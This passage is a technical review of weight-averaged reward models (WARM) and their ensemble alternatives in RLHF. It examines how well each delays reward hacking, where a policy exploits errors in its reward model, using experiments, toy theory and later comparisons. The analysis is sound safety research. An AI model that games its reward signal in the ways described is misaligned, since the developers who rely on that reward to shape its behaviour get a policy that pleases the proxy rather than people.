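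Policies trained against the two-model ensemble began hacking early, and their control rewards were well below those of policies trained against WARM with M = 2, which averages the weights of the same two reward models. This is surprising, because the two methods had almost identical accuracy on the shifted comparisons. Ramé and colleagues never ran an ensemble of six or ten because of the compute required, so their results don't show whether a large ensemble would match a large weight average. A developer with limited compute may not care, since even the two-model ensemble takes twice as much compute to run as the ten-model average. But the reinforcement learning evidence on whether averaging weights is inherently better than averaging predictions comes from only two pairs of reward models, one trained on clean labels and the other on partly swapped ones. The paper also mentions no repeats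 of the reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to say how much of any gap between two curves is due to chance.

### The headline win rates

PaLM-L preferred the summaries of the M = 6 WARM policy at step 3,500 to those of the SFT model 99.8% of the time, the highest win rate of any policy. But ordinary reinforcement learning already won 98.5% of such comparisons, according to the slides, so the SFT model is too weak a baseline to separate the two methods.

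The same M = 6 policy won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on the best single reward model, a result Ramé and colleagues report in their abstract. The two reward models differed in accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the policies trained on them differed greatly. This is plausible because the accuracy test uses a fixed set of summaries, whereas reinforcement learning steers the policy towards whatever summaries the reward model overrates. A few exploitable errors can therefore matter a great deal in training while barely affecting average accuracy on a test set.

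In this comparison, the WARM policy is from step 3,500, its best by control reward, and its opponent is from step 3,000. The paper gives no reason for choosing step 3,000. If that was close to the opponent's own peak, the comparison is fair and probably the most useful one, since a developer would also try to stop each run at its best point. Policies trained with WARM, even with M = 2, beat the same opponent over a wide range of training steps, so the result doesn't depend on a single WARM checkpoint.

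Ramé and colleagues also compared policies after equal numbers of steps, from 2,000 to 6,000. Against the other policies in the main experiment, the M = 6 policy did not always win, and results ranged from one side losing almost every comparison to the other winning around 80%. The policy most likely to have beaten it is M = 10 late in training, which was slower to collapse. In a second comparison, they matched M = 6 against the best single reward model at three strengths of the KL penalty. The plotted scale for WARM's win rate runs from 20% to 80%, which suggests that the policy trained on the single model was ahead for some combinations of step and penalty. The 79.4% figure is therefore near the top of what WARM achieved against a single reward model, rather than typical.

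### Changing the KL penalty

Ramé and colleagues set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.003 in the main experiment. They also tried a weaker and a stronger penalty, and used the stronger one for the runs with swapped labels. The table gives the approximate extent of their plots, which cover all the policies in each setting.

| Labels | β | Training steps | Highest KL | Range of control reward |
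|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.001 | 8,000 | 2,000 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Clean | 0.003 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 3 to 11 |
| Clean | 0.01 | 17,500 | 700 | 2 to 10 |
| 25% swapped | 0.01 | 10,000 | 175 | 4 to 7 |

These distances are far larger than the 5.9 of best-of-1,000 sampling. At β = 0.003, a KL of 1,000 subtracts three points from the training objective, so drifting that far raises the objective only if the proxy's score rises by more than three points.

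With clean labels, the best control reward was similar at all three penalty strengths, around 10 or 11. The strength had more effect on how far the policies drifted and how low the worst policy's control reward ended up. Under the weakest penalty, at least one policy's control reward fell to about −7.5, far below that of the SFT model from which every run began. This fits Gao and colleagues' view that the penalty works much like early stopping.

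A strong KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model but risked holding it back before it had learned all it usefully could from the proxy reward. Ramé and colleagues found that the best penalty strength, β, was lower for WARM than for a single reward model, because the policy could move further from the SFT model before WARM's errors began to harm it. Keeping the old penalty after switching to WARM may therefore miss part of the benefit, but lowering it leaves less protection if the averaged model is wrong. Ramé and colleagues tested M = 10 only at β = 0.003, so it isn't known whether its collapse would still be delayed under a weaker penalty.

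Averaging did not undo the damage from swapping a quarter of the labels. Averaging more reward models again gave a better KL-reward front, but the highest control reward was about 7, compared with about 10 for clean labels at the same β. Some of this drop may come from the KL penalty rather than from less accurate reward models. When a quarter of the labels are swapped, even a clearly better summary wins only 75% of its comparisons in the training data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1, while clean labels would allow a much larger difference. When the scores of good and bad summaries differ less, the same β restrains the policy more, and these policies did stay much closer to the SFT model.

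### One labeler and one task

PaLM-L both labeled the comparisons used to train the reward models and judged the summaries for the win rates. If it rated confident-sounding summaries higher than people do, the reward models would learn this preference, the policy would exploit it, and PaLM-L would rate the result as an improvement. The win rates can therefore expose the reward models' errors in imitating PaLM-L, but not PaLM-L's own errors, which matter at least as much in practice because the goal is to please people.

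Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments would have been ideal and say they used an AI labeler because it was cheaper. They cite earlier work in which this labeling method performed about as well as human labelers. That result is reassuring for ordinary summaries, but it is weak evidence about the strange ones a policy may produce after thousands of optimization steps, where the labeler's weaknesses are most likely to show.

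The control reward is only a partial check. It and the win rates come from different networks and broadly agree, so the results are unlikely to be an artifact of one judge. But the control model belongs to the same family as the proxies and the labeler, and it was only about four points more accurate than the proxies on the shifted comparisons. A bias shared by all three, such as one toward longer summaries, could go undetected in both tests.

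All the evidence on hacking also comes from one task, TL;DR summarization. The summaries are short, and the post contains everything needed to judge them. Chatbots handle a much wider range of requests, and their answers can be long, technical or impossible to check from the prompt alone. Every reward model and every policy trained by reinforcement learning was a PaLM model. The only other architecture, T5, was used just to write candidate summaries.

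The conference version adds a small test on a second kind of data, Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ramé and colleagues trained two reward models on both sets of comparisons together. Models made by interpolating between the two models' weights were at least as accurate on either set as linear mode connectivity requires. They then trained one reward model only on helpfulness and another only on harmlessness, and the average of the two could judge both qualities. The test measured only the reward models' accuracy. They did not train a policy against any of these models, so the test provides no evidence about whether averaging would delay reward hacking in a chatbot.

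## Why might averaging weights beat averaging predictions?

In reinforcement learning, policies trained against the average of two reward models' weights did much better than those trained against the average of the same models' scores. The case for weight averaging so far doesn't predict this, because averaging weights works when the networks are close together, and close networks should give almost the same result whether one averages their weights or their scores. Ramé and colleagues argue that the small remaining difference matters because averaging weights reduces the influence of whatever only some of the networks have learned.

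### Why the two averages nearly agree

Take M reward models with weights φ₁ to φ_M. Let φ̄ be the average of those weights, and let dᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ be the step from the average to model i. For a fixed prompt and response, a Taylor expansion approximates each model's score using the score, slope and curvature at the average:

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g·dᵢ + ½ dᵢᵀH dᵢ

Here g contains the first derivatives of the score with respect to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives. A prediction ensemble averages the M scores. The steps dᵢ add up to zero, so the slope terms cancel and leave

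ensemble score ≈ r(φ̄) + (1/2M) Σ dᵢᵀH dᵢ

The first term, r(φ̄), is the score of the weight average. Each individual model's score therefore differs from it in proportion to the model's distance from φ̄, but the ensemble's score differs from it only in proportion to the distance squared. The small network in the earlier example behaves this way.

Both methods cancel the slope terms completely, so to a first approximation they remove the same random errors. On this account, a weight average performs no better than an ensemble but takes less compute to run. This fits well with the accuracies of the PaLM-XXS reward models on shifted comparisons, where the curves for the two methods almost coincide.

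*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) gives some evidence on how close the networks must be. It tests a similar approximation on logistic regression, which is simple enough for exact calculation. The paper merges models for two tasks and uses the curvature to predict how much the merge will raise the loss. The median error was 2.9% at a tenth of the full merging weight. At the full weight it was 22%, and in the worst tenth of cases it was at least 62%. Reward models trained on the same dataset are probably closer together than models for different tasks, but they also have many layers, unlike logistic regression.

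The second-order difference can also favor one method consistently. Wortsman and colleagues approximated the gap in loss between a two-model soup and the corresponding ensemble. One term in their formula favors the soup when the loss curves upward along the line between the two models. In tests on image models with different learning rates, random seeds and mixing proportions, the approximation correlated strongly with the true gap and usually predicted which method would win, once they excluded the highest learning rate. So a weight average can beat an ensemble even when the networks are close, but the margin should be small.

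### Training on swapped labels

To find where the two methods differ, Ramé and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on data with 25% of the labels swapped, then measured accuracy separately on four groups of comparisons. The table gives the approximate range of accuracies in their plots for one pair of models. The plots cover the weight average, the ensemble and the accuracy expected from interpolating between the two models.

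| Comparisons | Plotted accuracy | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training, swapped labels | 45% to 49% | Lower |
| Training, correct labels | 89.4% to 90.2% | Slightly lower |
| Held-out, same source as training | 76.6% to 77.8% | Similar or slightly higher |
| Shifted | 70.8% to 71.6% | Higher |

In the first row, high accuracy is bad because the model is agreeing with labels known to be wrong. The weight average agreed with them less often than the ensemble did. It also fit the correct training labels slightly less well than the ensemble, but did better on the shifted comparisons. Ramé and colleagues conclude that weight averaging memorizes less and generalizes better.

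A good deal of memorization remained, however. A reward model that had memorized nothing would agree with a swapped label only when it misjudged the pair. Based on the held-out accuracy, that would happen about 23% of the time, but even the lowest plotted rate of agreement is nearly twice that.

The advantage on shifted data was also small, and Ramé and colleagues overstate it when they call the weight average "far better" there. The whole plot spans only 0.8 percentage points. They repeated the test with eight other pairs, and for five of them the plot for shifted data spans about one point or less. A histogram of the differences between the two methods, across all four groups, runs from about −6 to +2 points, with the larger differences on the swapped labels, where the weight average scored lower. The advantage on shifted data is probably real, because its direction was consistent across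 pairs and, with 92,000 shifted comparisons, even a gap of half a point is unlikely to be sampling noise.

Agreement with the swapped labels varied much more between pairs than between the two methods of averaging, ranging from about 32% to 58% across the eight extra plots. This suggests that training conditions affect memorization more than the choice between averaging weights and averaging predictions does. Ramé and colleagues didn't compare the weight average with a single model trained for fewer steps or with stronger dropout, either of which might also have reduced memorization. Their experiment therefore distinguishes weight averaging from ensembling, but it doesn't show that weight averaging is an especially good way to handle bad labels.

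### A feature has to pass through both layers

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified network adapted from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023). The network predicts a label y, which is either 1 or −1. Its input consists of several features, each a vector close to y·zⱼ, where zⱼ is a fixed direction for feature j. One feature might represent the factual accuracy of a summary, and another a quirk of a few training examples.

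The first layer selects features. For each one, fⱼ is 1 if a training run has learned it and 0 if not. The second layer then responds to the features that the first layer lets through, and with unlimited data its best weights are Σ fⱼzⱼ. If the directions zⱼ are all at right angles, the output is

r(x) ≈ y Σ fⱼ × fⱼ × |zⱼ|²

The factor fⱼ appears twice because the first layer must pass the feature on and the second must respond to it. In a single network the repetition makes no difference, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0.

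Averaging weights gives less weight than averaging predictions to features that only some runs have learned. If a share kⱼ of the M runs has learned feature j, an ensemble gives the feature weight kⱼ, because it averages the finished outputs. A weight average averages each layer separately, so the feature is scaled by kⱼ in both layers and gets weight kⱼ². With two runs, a feature that only one has learned counts for a half in the ensemble but a quarter in the weight average. A feature that both have learned counts fully in either.

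Now let pⱼ be the probability that a run learns feature j. As M grows without limit, kⱼ approaches pⱼ, so the weights approach pⱼ in the ensemble and pⱼ² in the weight average. This limit is the result that Ramé and colleagues report. For a finite number of independent runs, kⱼ has mean pⱼ and variance pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/M. The expected weight of the feature in the weight average is the squared mean plus the variance:

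pⱼ² + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/M = pⱼ/M + (1 − 1/M)pⱼ²

The table compares a common feature, which 90% of runs learn, with a rare one that 20% learn.

| Combination | Common feature | Rare feature | Rare relative to common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of any size | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.22 |
| Weight average, M = 2 | 0.855 | 0.120 | 0.14 |
| Weight average, M = 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 0.08 |
| Weight average, M = 10 | 0.819 | 0.056 | 0.07 |
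| Weight average, no limit on M | 0.810 | 0.040 | 0.05 |

Adding members to an ensemble makes its output less variable but doesn't change these expected weights, whereas adding members to a weight average further reduces the expected weight on the rare feature. Most of that reduction occurs by M = 6.

If memorizing a bad label depends on features that differ from run to run, averaging the weights will weaken those features. That would explain why the weight average agreed less with the swapped labels and was slightly less accurate on correct training labels, which memorization also helps fit. These features are useless or harmful on new data, so weakening them should improve accuracy there.

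### How far the two-layer model carries over

The argument leaves out the pre-trained network that every run starts from. Lin and colleagues account for it in an appendix by expanding a two-layer network around a shared starting point. In this expansion, the output has a fixed part, a part that depends on the changes in one layer at a time, and a part that multiplies the changes in both layers. Averaging weights and averaging predictions give the same result for all but the last part, which is the smallest when the changes are small.

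The full discount applies only to features that fine-tuning builds from nothing, and it nearly disappears when fine-tuning strengthens a path that already exists. In the earlier toy network, the output is the product of x and two weights that both start at 1. If one run raises both weights to 1.1 and the other leaves them alone, the first run has learned a change of 0.21x. The ensemble keeps 0.105x of that change. The weight average sets both weights to 1.05, so its output is 1.1025x and it keeps 0.1025x, only about 2% less than the ensemble. If both weights had started at 0 and one run had raised them to 0.1, the ensemble would keep 0.005x and the weight average would keep half as much, 0.0025x.

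Reward models start from a trained language model and, in WARM, a trained scoring layer, so much of what they use can probably already affect the score before fine-tuning begins. This would fit the very small differences on shifted data, and it suggests that the effect is smaller in real reward models than the ratios in the table imply.

The model also assumes that a run learns a feature either completely or not at all. Suppose instead that run i learns it with strength sᵢ in both layers. The ensemble then weights the feature by the average of sᵢ², and the weight average weights it by the square of the average sᵢ. The difference is the variance of the strength across runs, so weight averaging reduces a feature's weight relative to the ensemble only when its strength varies between runs. If every run learns a bad cue with strength 0.3, both methods give it a weight of 0.09.

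Real features are also unlikely to be at right angles to one another. If two runs learn unrelated quirks, the ensemble gives the quirks a combined weight of 1, while the weight average gives them ½. But if the quirks are nearly the same, the second layer of each run responds to the feature the other run selects, and the weight average also gives them a combined weight of about 1. Weight averaging can therefore fail to suppress similar quirks even when no two runs learn exactly the same one.

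Another difficulty is that the original theory doesn't include memorization. Lin and colleagues assume unlimited training data and note that fitting label noise then contributes nothing to the errors. Ramé and colleagues extend the model by treating a memorized quirk as a feature with a low probability of being learned. This analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Finally, language models have many more than two layers. In the first version of their paper, Ramé and colleagues said that a network with L layers would give a feature the weight pᴸ "in full generality". In the conference version, they claimed this only if similar assumptions hold at each layer, and left weaker assumptions to future work. That caution is warranted, because with 20 layers, a feature that 99% of runs learn would get a weight of 0.82, and one that 90% learn would get only 0.12. The weight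 average would then lose much of what nearly all its members had learned, which is hard to reconcile with how closely its accuracy matches the ensemble's.

### Shared features can be wrong

Ramé and colleagues connect their result to research on invariance, which looks for cues that predict the label in every environment. A cue such as the background of a photo may work in one environment and fail in another, so keeping only the cues that always work removes many shortcuts. They suggest that weight averaging similarly keeps the cues that every run learns.

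The analogy between training runs and environments is limited. Different environments expose a shortcut because it fails in some of them, but WARM's runs all train on the same comparisons, so a shortcut that works in those comparisons is available to every run. Agreement between runs is therefore good evidence that a cue is easy to learn from the data, but not that it is the right cue.

Lin and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from their model, that averaging helps by combining different shortcuts so that no single one dominates. They started from a puzzling result with WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a pre-trained image model with those of a fine-tuned version. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong. Their example is a brown dog standing on grass. One model relies on the background and gives scores of 0.4 for dog,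 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The other relies on the fur and gives 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel. Both models choose the wrong animal, but averaging their scores gives 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for each of the others, so dog has the highest score.

Averaging either weights or predictions beats using a single model because the models learn different shortcuts. Which average does better depends on the features the models share. In Lin and colleagues' theory, weight averaging and ensembling make the same predictions if the two models have no features in common, but weight averaging gives any shared features twice as much relative weight as ensembling does.

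The benefit can be small in simulations. In one set, each model used two reliable features and three shortcuts, and the test data usually broke the link between a shortcut and the correct class. When the models shared no features, both methods reached 97.4% accuracy. When they shared one reliable feature and one shortcut, the weight average reached 94.3% and the ensemble 94.0%. In a larger example, where the models shared four reliable features and only one shortcut, the weight average reached 99.9% and the ensemble 98.9%.

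But the same mechanism can do harm. If the models in the smaller example instead share one shortcut and no reliable feature, the ensemble's accuracy is 94.6%, while the weight average's is only 75.5%, worse than the 86.5% of either model alone. These figures come from counting the possible outcomes, with ties broken at random. Weight averaging is the better choice when the features that runs share are mostly right, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they are.

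### Flatness and smoothness

Other explanations don't depend on which features the runs share. One is that weight averages sit in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. New data shifts the landscape, and this should raise the loss less for a network in the middle of a wide, flat region than for one near the edge. Cha and colleagues made this argument in 2021 for SWAD, which averages weights within a single training run.

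Lin and colleagues doubt the flatness explanation, repeating the DiWA paper's objections that the bound behind it contains an uncontrolled term and that flatness fails to explain many experimental results. Ramé and colleagues list flatness among the known benefits of weight averaging, but they didn't measure it in their reward models, so there is little reason to credit flatness with WARM's advantage over the ensemble.

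Ramé and colleagues put more emphasis on smoothness, meaning that a small change to the response should cause only a small change in the score. If a trivial rewording raises the reward sharply, reinforcement learning will train the policy to use it. They argue that weight averaging removes fragile features, which makes the reward smoother, and they cite research on imitation learning that found smooth rewards essential for good performance.

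This is plausible, but a prediction ensemble is smooth too. If a slight change to the response can move each member's score by at most some amount, it can move their average by no more than that. Averaging also shrinks sharp jumps that occur in only one member. A weight average would have to shrink those jumps even more to be smoother than the ensemble, so the smoothness argument reduces to the one about discounting rare features. Ramé and colleagues report no smoothness measurements for either method.

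More recent evidence from image classifiers supports the idea that mixing weights can have effects that mixing predictions does not. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of classifiers from different random starts and reordered the units of one network to match the other. They then moved one network's weights slightly towards its partner's. For networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points.

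The direction of the move mattered. Moving the same distance in a random direction changed accuracy by −0.002 points on average, and reversing the move for a random half of the weights lowered it by about 0.08 points. The gain therefore can't be explained by a general benefit from disturbing the weights. Combining weight mixing with prediction mixing also beat an ordinary prediction ensemble across the experiments, which suggests that the two methods have partly separate benefits.

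However, this result has limited relevance to WARM. Accuracy improved close to one of the original networks but fell towards the midpoint, which is the point WARM uses when it averages two models. Kiss and colleagues also had to align networks that shared no pre-training. The improvement was consistent but very small, as it was for WARM's accuracy on shifted comparisons.

### Can small accuracy gaps matter this much?

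A difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy seems too small to explain a large difference between trained policies. But reinforcement learning seeks out a reward model's errors, and the strength of the KL penalty determines how much each error matters. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

An error in the reward therefore enters through an exponential, and dividing by a small β magnifies it.

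Suppose that one SFT response in a thousand has some odd feature, and that all responses are equally good. One reward model overrates the odd responses by one point, and a second scores them correctly. In the two-layer model, the ensemble overrates them by half a point and the weight average by a quarter. With β = 0.1, the best policy for each reward would produce odd responses at these rates:

| Reward | Overrating | Share of odd responses |
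|---|---|---|
| First reward model alone | 1 point | 96% |
| Prediction ensemble | ½ point | 13% |
| Weight average | ¼ point | 1.2% |

Only about 0.2% of random pairs of SFT responses would include an odd one, so a test on such pairs could hardly distinguish the three rewards, even though the policies would be completely different.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically for a two-layer reward network. It also finds that a small prediction error on the original responses does not by itself guarantee a good policy, because the exponential can amplify mild errors where the reward is high. Lowering β brings the policy closer to high-reward responses but also makes errors in the learned reward more harmful. The paper doesn't study weight averaging, but its analysis shows that a small gap in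 accuracy need not have small consequences.

The same calculation suggests why averaging delayed reward hacking without preventing it. At β = 0.003, the value used in WARM's main experiment, overrating odd responses by even a quarter of a point multiplies their odds by e^83, so they would dominate the best policy under all three rewards. A smaller error could still slow the policy's progress towards odd responses, because the policy would have less to gain at each step.

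None of this shows that the discount on rare features caused WARM's advantage in reinforcement learning. The evidence for that advantage comes from few training runs, and chance differences between them pass through the same exponential. The shifted comparisons are only indirect evidence, because they mix summaries from many policies and probably include few that exploit the reward models under test. A sharper test would check whether the weight average overrates the summaries a policy produces as it begins to hack one reward model less than an ensemble of the same networks does.

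## How do averaged reward models compare with ensembles in other tests?

Ramé and colleagues compared WARM with only one kind of ensemble, which takes the mean of two reward models' scores. Ensembles can also combine models with different architectures, and a developer can combine the scores in ways that penalize disagreement. Weight averaging allows neither, but it requires running only one network.

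### Mixed architectures and warning signs

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), mixing architectures was not enough to prevent reward hacking, at least when the policy was one of its own judges. The reason to mix them is that unrelated models should have different weaknesses. The paper used language models as judges in place of trained reward models. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on mathematics problems, and its reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. One judge was the policy itself, and the other three were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, whose weights could not be averaged together. The reward was noticeably smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

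Measuring disagreement between members is a more promising use of an ensemble. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained three reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter network with different random seeds. The models' scores differed far more on multiplication problems made of random numbers than on ordinary chat. The three examples in the paper all have correct answers, such as 233 × 6124 = 1426892, so the disagreement pointed to unfamiliar inputs rather than bad responses. Even so, on 2,000 held-out prompts, the ensemble's judgments were more accurate when the researchers discarded the cases with the most disagreement.

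A developer who uses WARM could still get part of this warning, because the original reward models still exist after averaging. Running six of them on a random 1% of the policy's responses would increase the computation needed for scoring by about 6%. These checks could reveal that the policy's responses had become unlike the reward models' training data, but they would not change the reward for the other 99%.

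### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores r₁ to r_k from k reward models into one reward:

mean: R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: R = the lowest of r₁, r₂, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. Suppose three reward models score two responses and λ is 0.5, the value that worked best in the best-of-N tests.

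| Response | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 5.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

One model's high score is enough to put B ahead under the mean rule. The other two rules put A ahead because two models score B low. A weight average is closest to the mean rule and would normally also give B about 2.5. The discount on rare features would apply in full, lowering B to 1.5, only if the extra 4.5 points came from a feature that a single run had learned from scratch.

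Reward scores have no natural zero, so one ensemble member may score every response three points lower than the others do. Under the worst-case rule, the minimum would then nearly always come from that member, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. Shifting all members' scores to the same average first avoids this. The mean rule doesn't need that step, because a constant shift in one member changes every response's reward by the same amount.

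Coste and colleagues tested the rules in 2023 on small open models, following the design of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and most of the proxies 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds, so each proxy started with a different random scoring layer. These differences don't harm an ensemble, but they could have spoiled an average of the proxies' weights.

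In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average result of single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with a quarter of the labels swapped. Reward hacking did not occur with the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did with the mean rule when labels were swapped.

Hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Combined with a small penalty of 0.01, they prevented it over 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The conservative rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

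The 2024 comparison therefore didn't test WARM against the kind of ensemble that did best in these experiments. WARM beat the mean of two scores, but that doesn't show that a weight average would beat the minimum of five.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble uses much of its compute and memory to repeat nearly the same network. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one network with three scoring layers, or heads. Each head computes its own score from the same internal features, and the lowest score becomes the reward. An extra head adds only a few thousand weights to a network of 1.3 billion.

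The minimum is essential to this design. If f is the list of features and h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the weights of the heads, the mean score is

(h₁·f + h₂·f + h₃·f) / 3 = ((h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 3)·f

Averaging the heads' predictions gives exactly the same score here as using a single head with averaged weights. A developer who wanted the mean could therefore discard the separate heads after training, but would need to keep them to compute the minimum.

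The three-headed model reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models in a test where the policy and proxies had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. It needed only one pass through the preference data, while the full ensemble needed at least three passes per member to prevent overoptimization. Ahmed and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds but did not report measurements of the memory or time saved. They also cite earlier work on summarization in which disagreement between heads on a shared network was only weakly related to the size of the errors. This is a natural weakness of the design, since a misleading feature in the shared network reaches every head.

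LoRA (low-rank adaptation) allows more variety. It freezes the original network and learns small corrections to its large weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-16 correction requires training 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. An ensemble can keep one copy of the original network and a separate set of corrections for each member. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which LoRA ensembles limited reward hacking better than separate linear heads did.

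However, LoRA saves more memory than computation. The corrections change the calculations inside the network, so each member still needs its own pass over every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes both LoRA and full ensembles for this extra computation, and seeks to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model instead. In principle, a developer could apply such an estimate to a weight average too.

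### Policies trained on averages and ensembles

Wolf and colleagues compared weight averaging with ensembling in their study of repeated training rounds. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. The researchers then trained a policy against the newest reward model alone, a weight average of all the reward models so far, or an ensemble of them. Most reward models had 70 million parameters. Each design ran with eight random seeds, except for one baseline that ran with four because of limited compute. That baseline started from the SFT model and used only the newest preferences and reward model.

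After four rounds, the methods performed about equally well up to a KL of roughly 50. Wolf and colleagues found no significant difference between the weight average and the mean ensemble except at middle KL values, where they don't specify which did better. Neither clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. Training one reward model on the pooled preferences from every round worked best. Each round had only 1,000 instructions, so each separate reward model had little data to learn from, and merging four of them did not make up for that.

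The reward models in this test learned from responses written by different policies, and each started with a random scoring layer, whereas WARM gives all its models the same trained one. The test is therefore not a direct replication of WARM, and weight averaging matched the mean ensemble under conditions unfavorable to it. But when Wolf and colleagues increased the reward models to 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved most and came close to the result from pooled data.

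WARM did better in a test on larger models. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, developed a training method called EPPO, which penalizes a change in the policy's final layer that tends to accompany reward hacking. They compared it with other defenses on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses to those of each competing policy, so a lower number means the competing policy did better.

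| Competing policy's training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 59% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
| Mean ensemble | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |
| WARM | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

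WARM did better than the mean ensemble on all four tests, by four to nine points. Against each of the conservative ensembles, and against a single reward model with an ordinary KL penalty, it did better on two tests and worse on two. These comparisons are indirect because Miao and colleagues matched each method only against EPPO. A policy that does better than another against EPPO can still lose to that other policy head to head.

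Fu and Xue included WARM as a baseline for UMM-RM, which averages weights within a single reward model. They copy the feed-forward part of each chosen layer eight times and train the copies, called experts, together. One expert processes every token, and a router sends each token to a few of the other seven. After training, they average the experts back into one ordinary layer. The expert that processes every token counts for 75% of the average, and the other seven divide the remaining 25% in proportions learned from 1,000 preference pairs. Because the experts begin as identical copies and train within the same network, they share the starting point that averaging requires.

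On TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, policies trained against the stronger versions of UMM-RM generally reached higher gold rewards than those trained against WARM or any of the three kinds of ensemble. The gold rewards of the UMM-RM policies still declined after peaking. Fu and Xue don't rank WARM, which averaged three models, against the ensembles, which had four members each. The responses themselves didn't always show a clear advantage over an ensemble. With a language model as judge, the best UMM-RM policy won 22.0% of its comparisons with the mean-ensemble policy, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. A version of UMM-RM that used fewer experts at a time during training lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won.

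The single reward models in this study were also very weak. The TinyLlama model chose the better response in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The best UMM-RM reached 57.6% and the mean ensemble 55.0%, so even the improved models were not much better than guessing. The same ranking may not hold for reward models accurate enough to use.

A direct replication would train several reward models on the same set of comparisons, then train policies against both their weight average and an ensemble of them. Wolf and colleagues used different data for different reward models, Fu and Xue built WARM and the ensembles from different reward models, and Miao and colleagues compared each approach only with their own method.

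### Averaging other kinds of scoring model

Whether averaging helps can also depend on what a model's output means. Lou and colleagues built reward models that predict ratings for several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. One version outputs a single number for each quality. The other two express uncertainty by outputting a mean and a standard deviation. One of these is trained by drawing a random score from its predicted distribution and reducing the squared error. The other is trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible.

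For each version, Lou and colleagues averaged the weights of two models trained with different seeds and tested the averaged model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response comparisons. Averaging improved the single-number version slightly and the random-score version much more, but it made the maximum-likelihood version worse. They suggest that averaging adds noise to the weights, and that training with random scores had already made the random-score version tolerant of noise. The test used only two seeds and trained no policies, so it can't establish whether this explanation is right.

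Averaging harmed the maximum-likelihood version, which was also the best at estimating uncertainty and the only one the paper recommends for penalizing responses with high estimated uncertainty. That penalty substantially improved policies in the paper's reinforcement learning tests, so the result is a problem for anyone hoping to combine weight averaging with built-in uncertainty estimates.

More encouraging evidence comes from value models, which predict the eventual reward of an unfinished response and can guide a language model as it chooses each word. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained separate seven-billion-parameter value models for different goals, then guided the same language model with either a single model made by averaging their weights or the combined predictions of the separate models. They scored the range of trade-offs each method offered between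 two goals by hypervolume, the area that the results cover above a fixed reference point.

Averaging the weights of value models trained directly to predict reward lowered hypervolume by 1.9% for helpfulness and harmlessness, 3.1% for the faithfulness and quality of summaries, and 7.9% for helpfulness and humor. The paper's discussion mentions only the 1.9% loss. Plain averaging worked better for a second kind of value model, derived from how reinforcement learning had changed a policy's word probabilities. It changed hypervolume by −1.3%, +1.5% and −0.3% on the same three pairs of goals. Averaging nearly halved the running time for both kinds of model.

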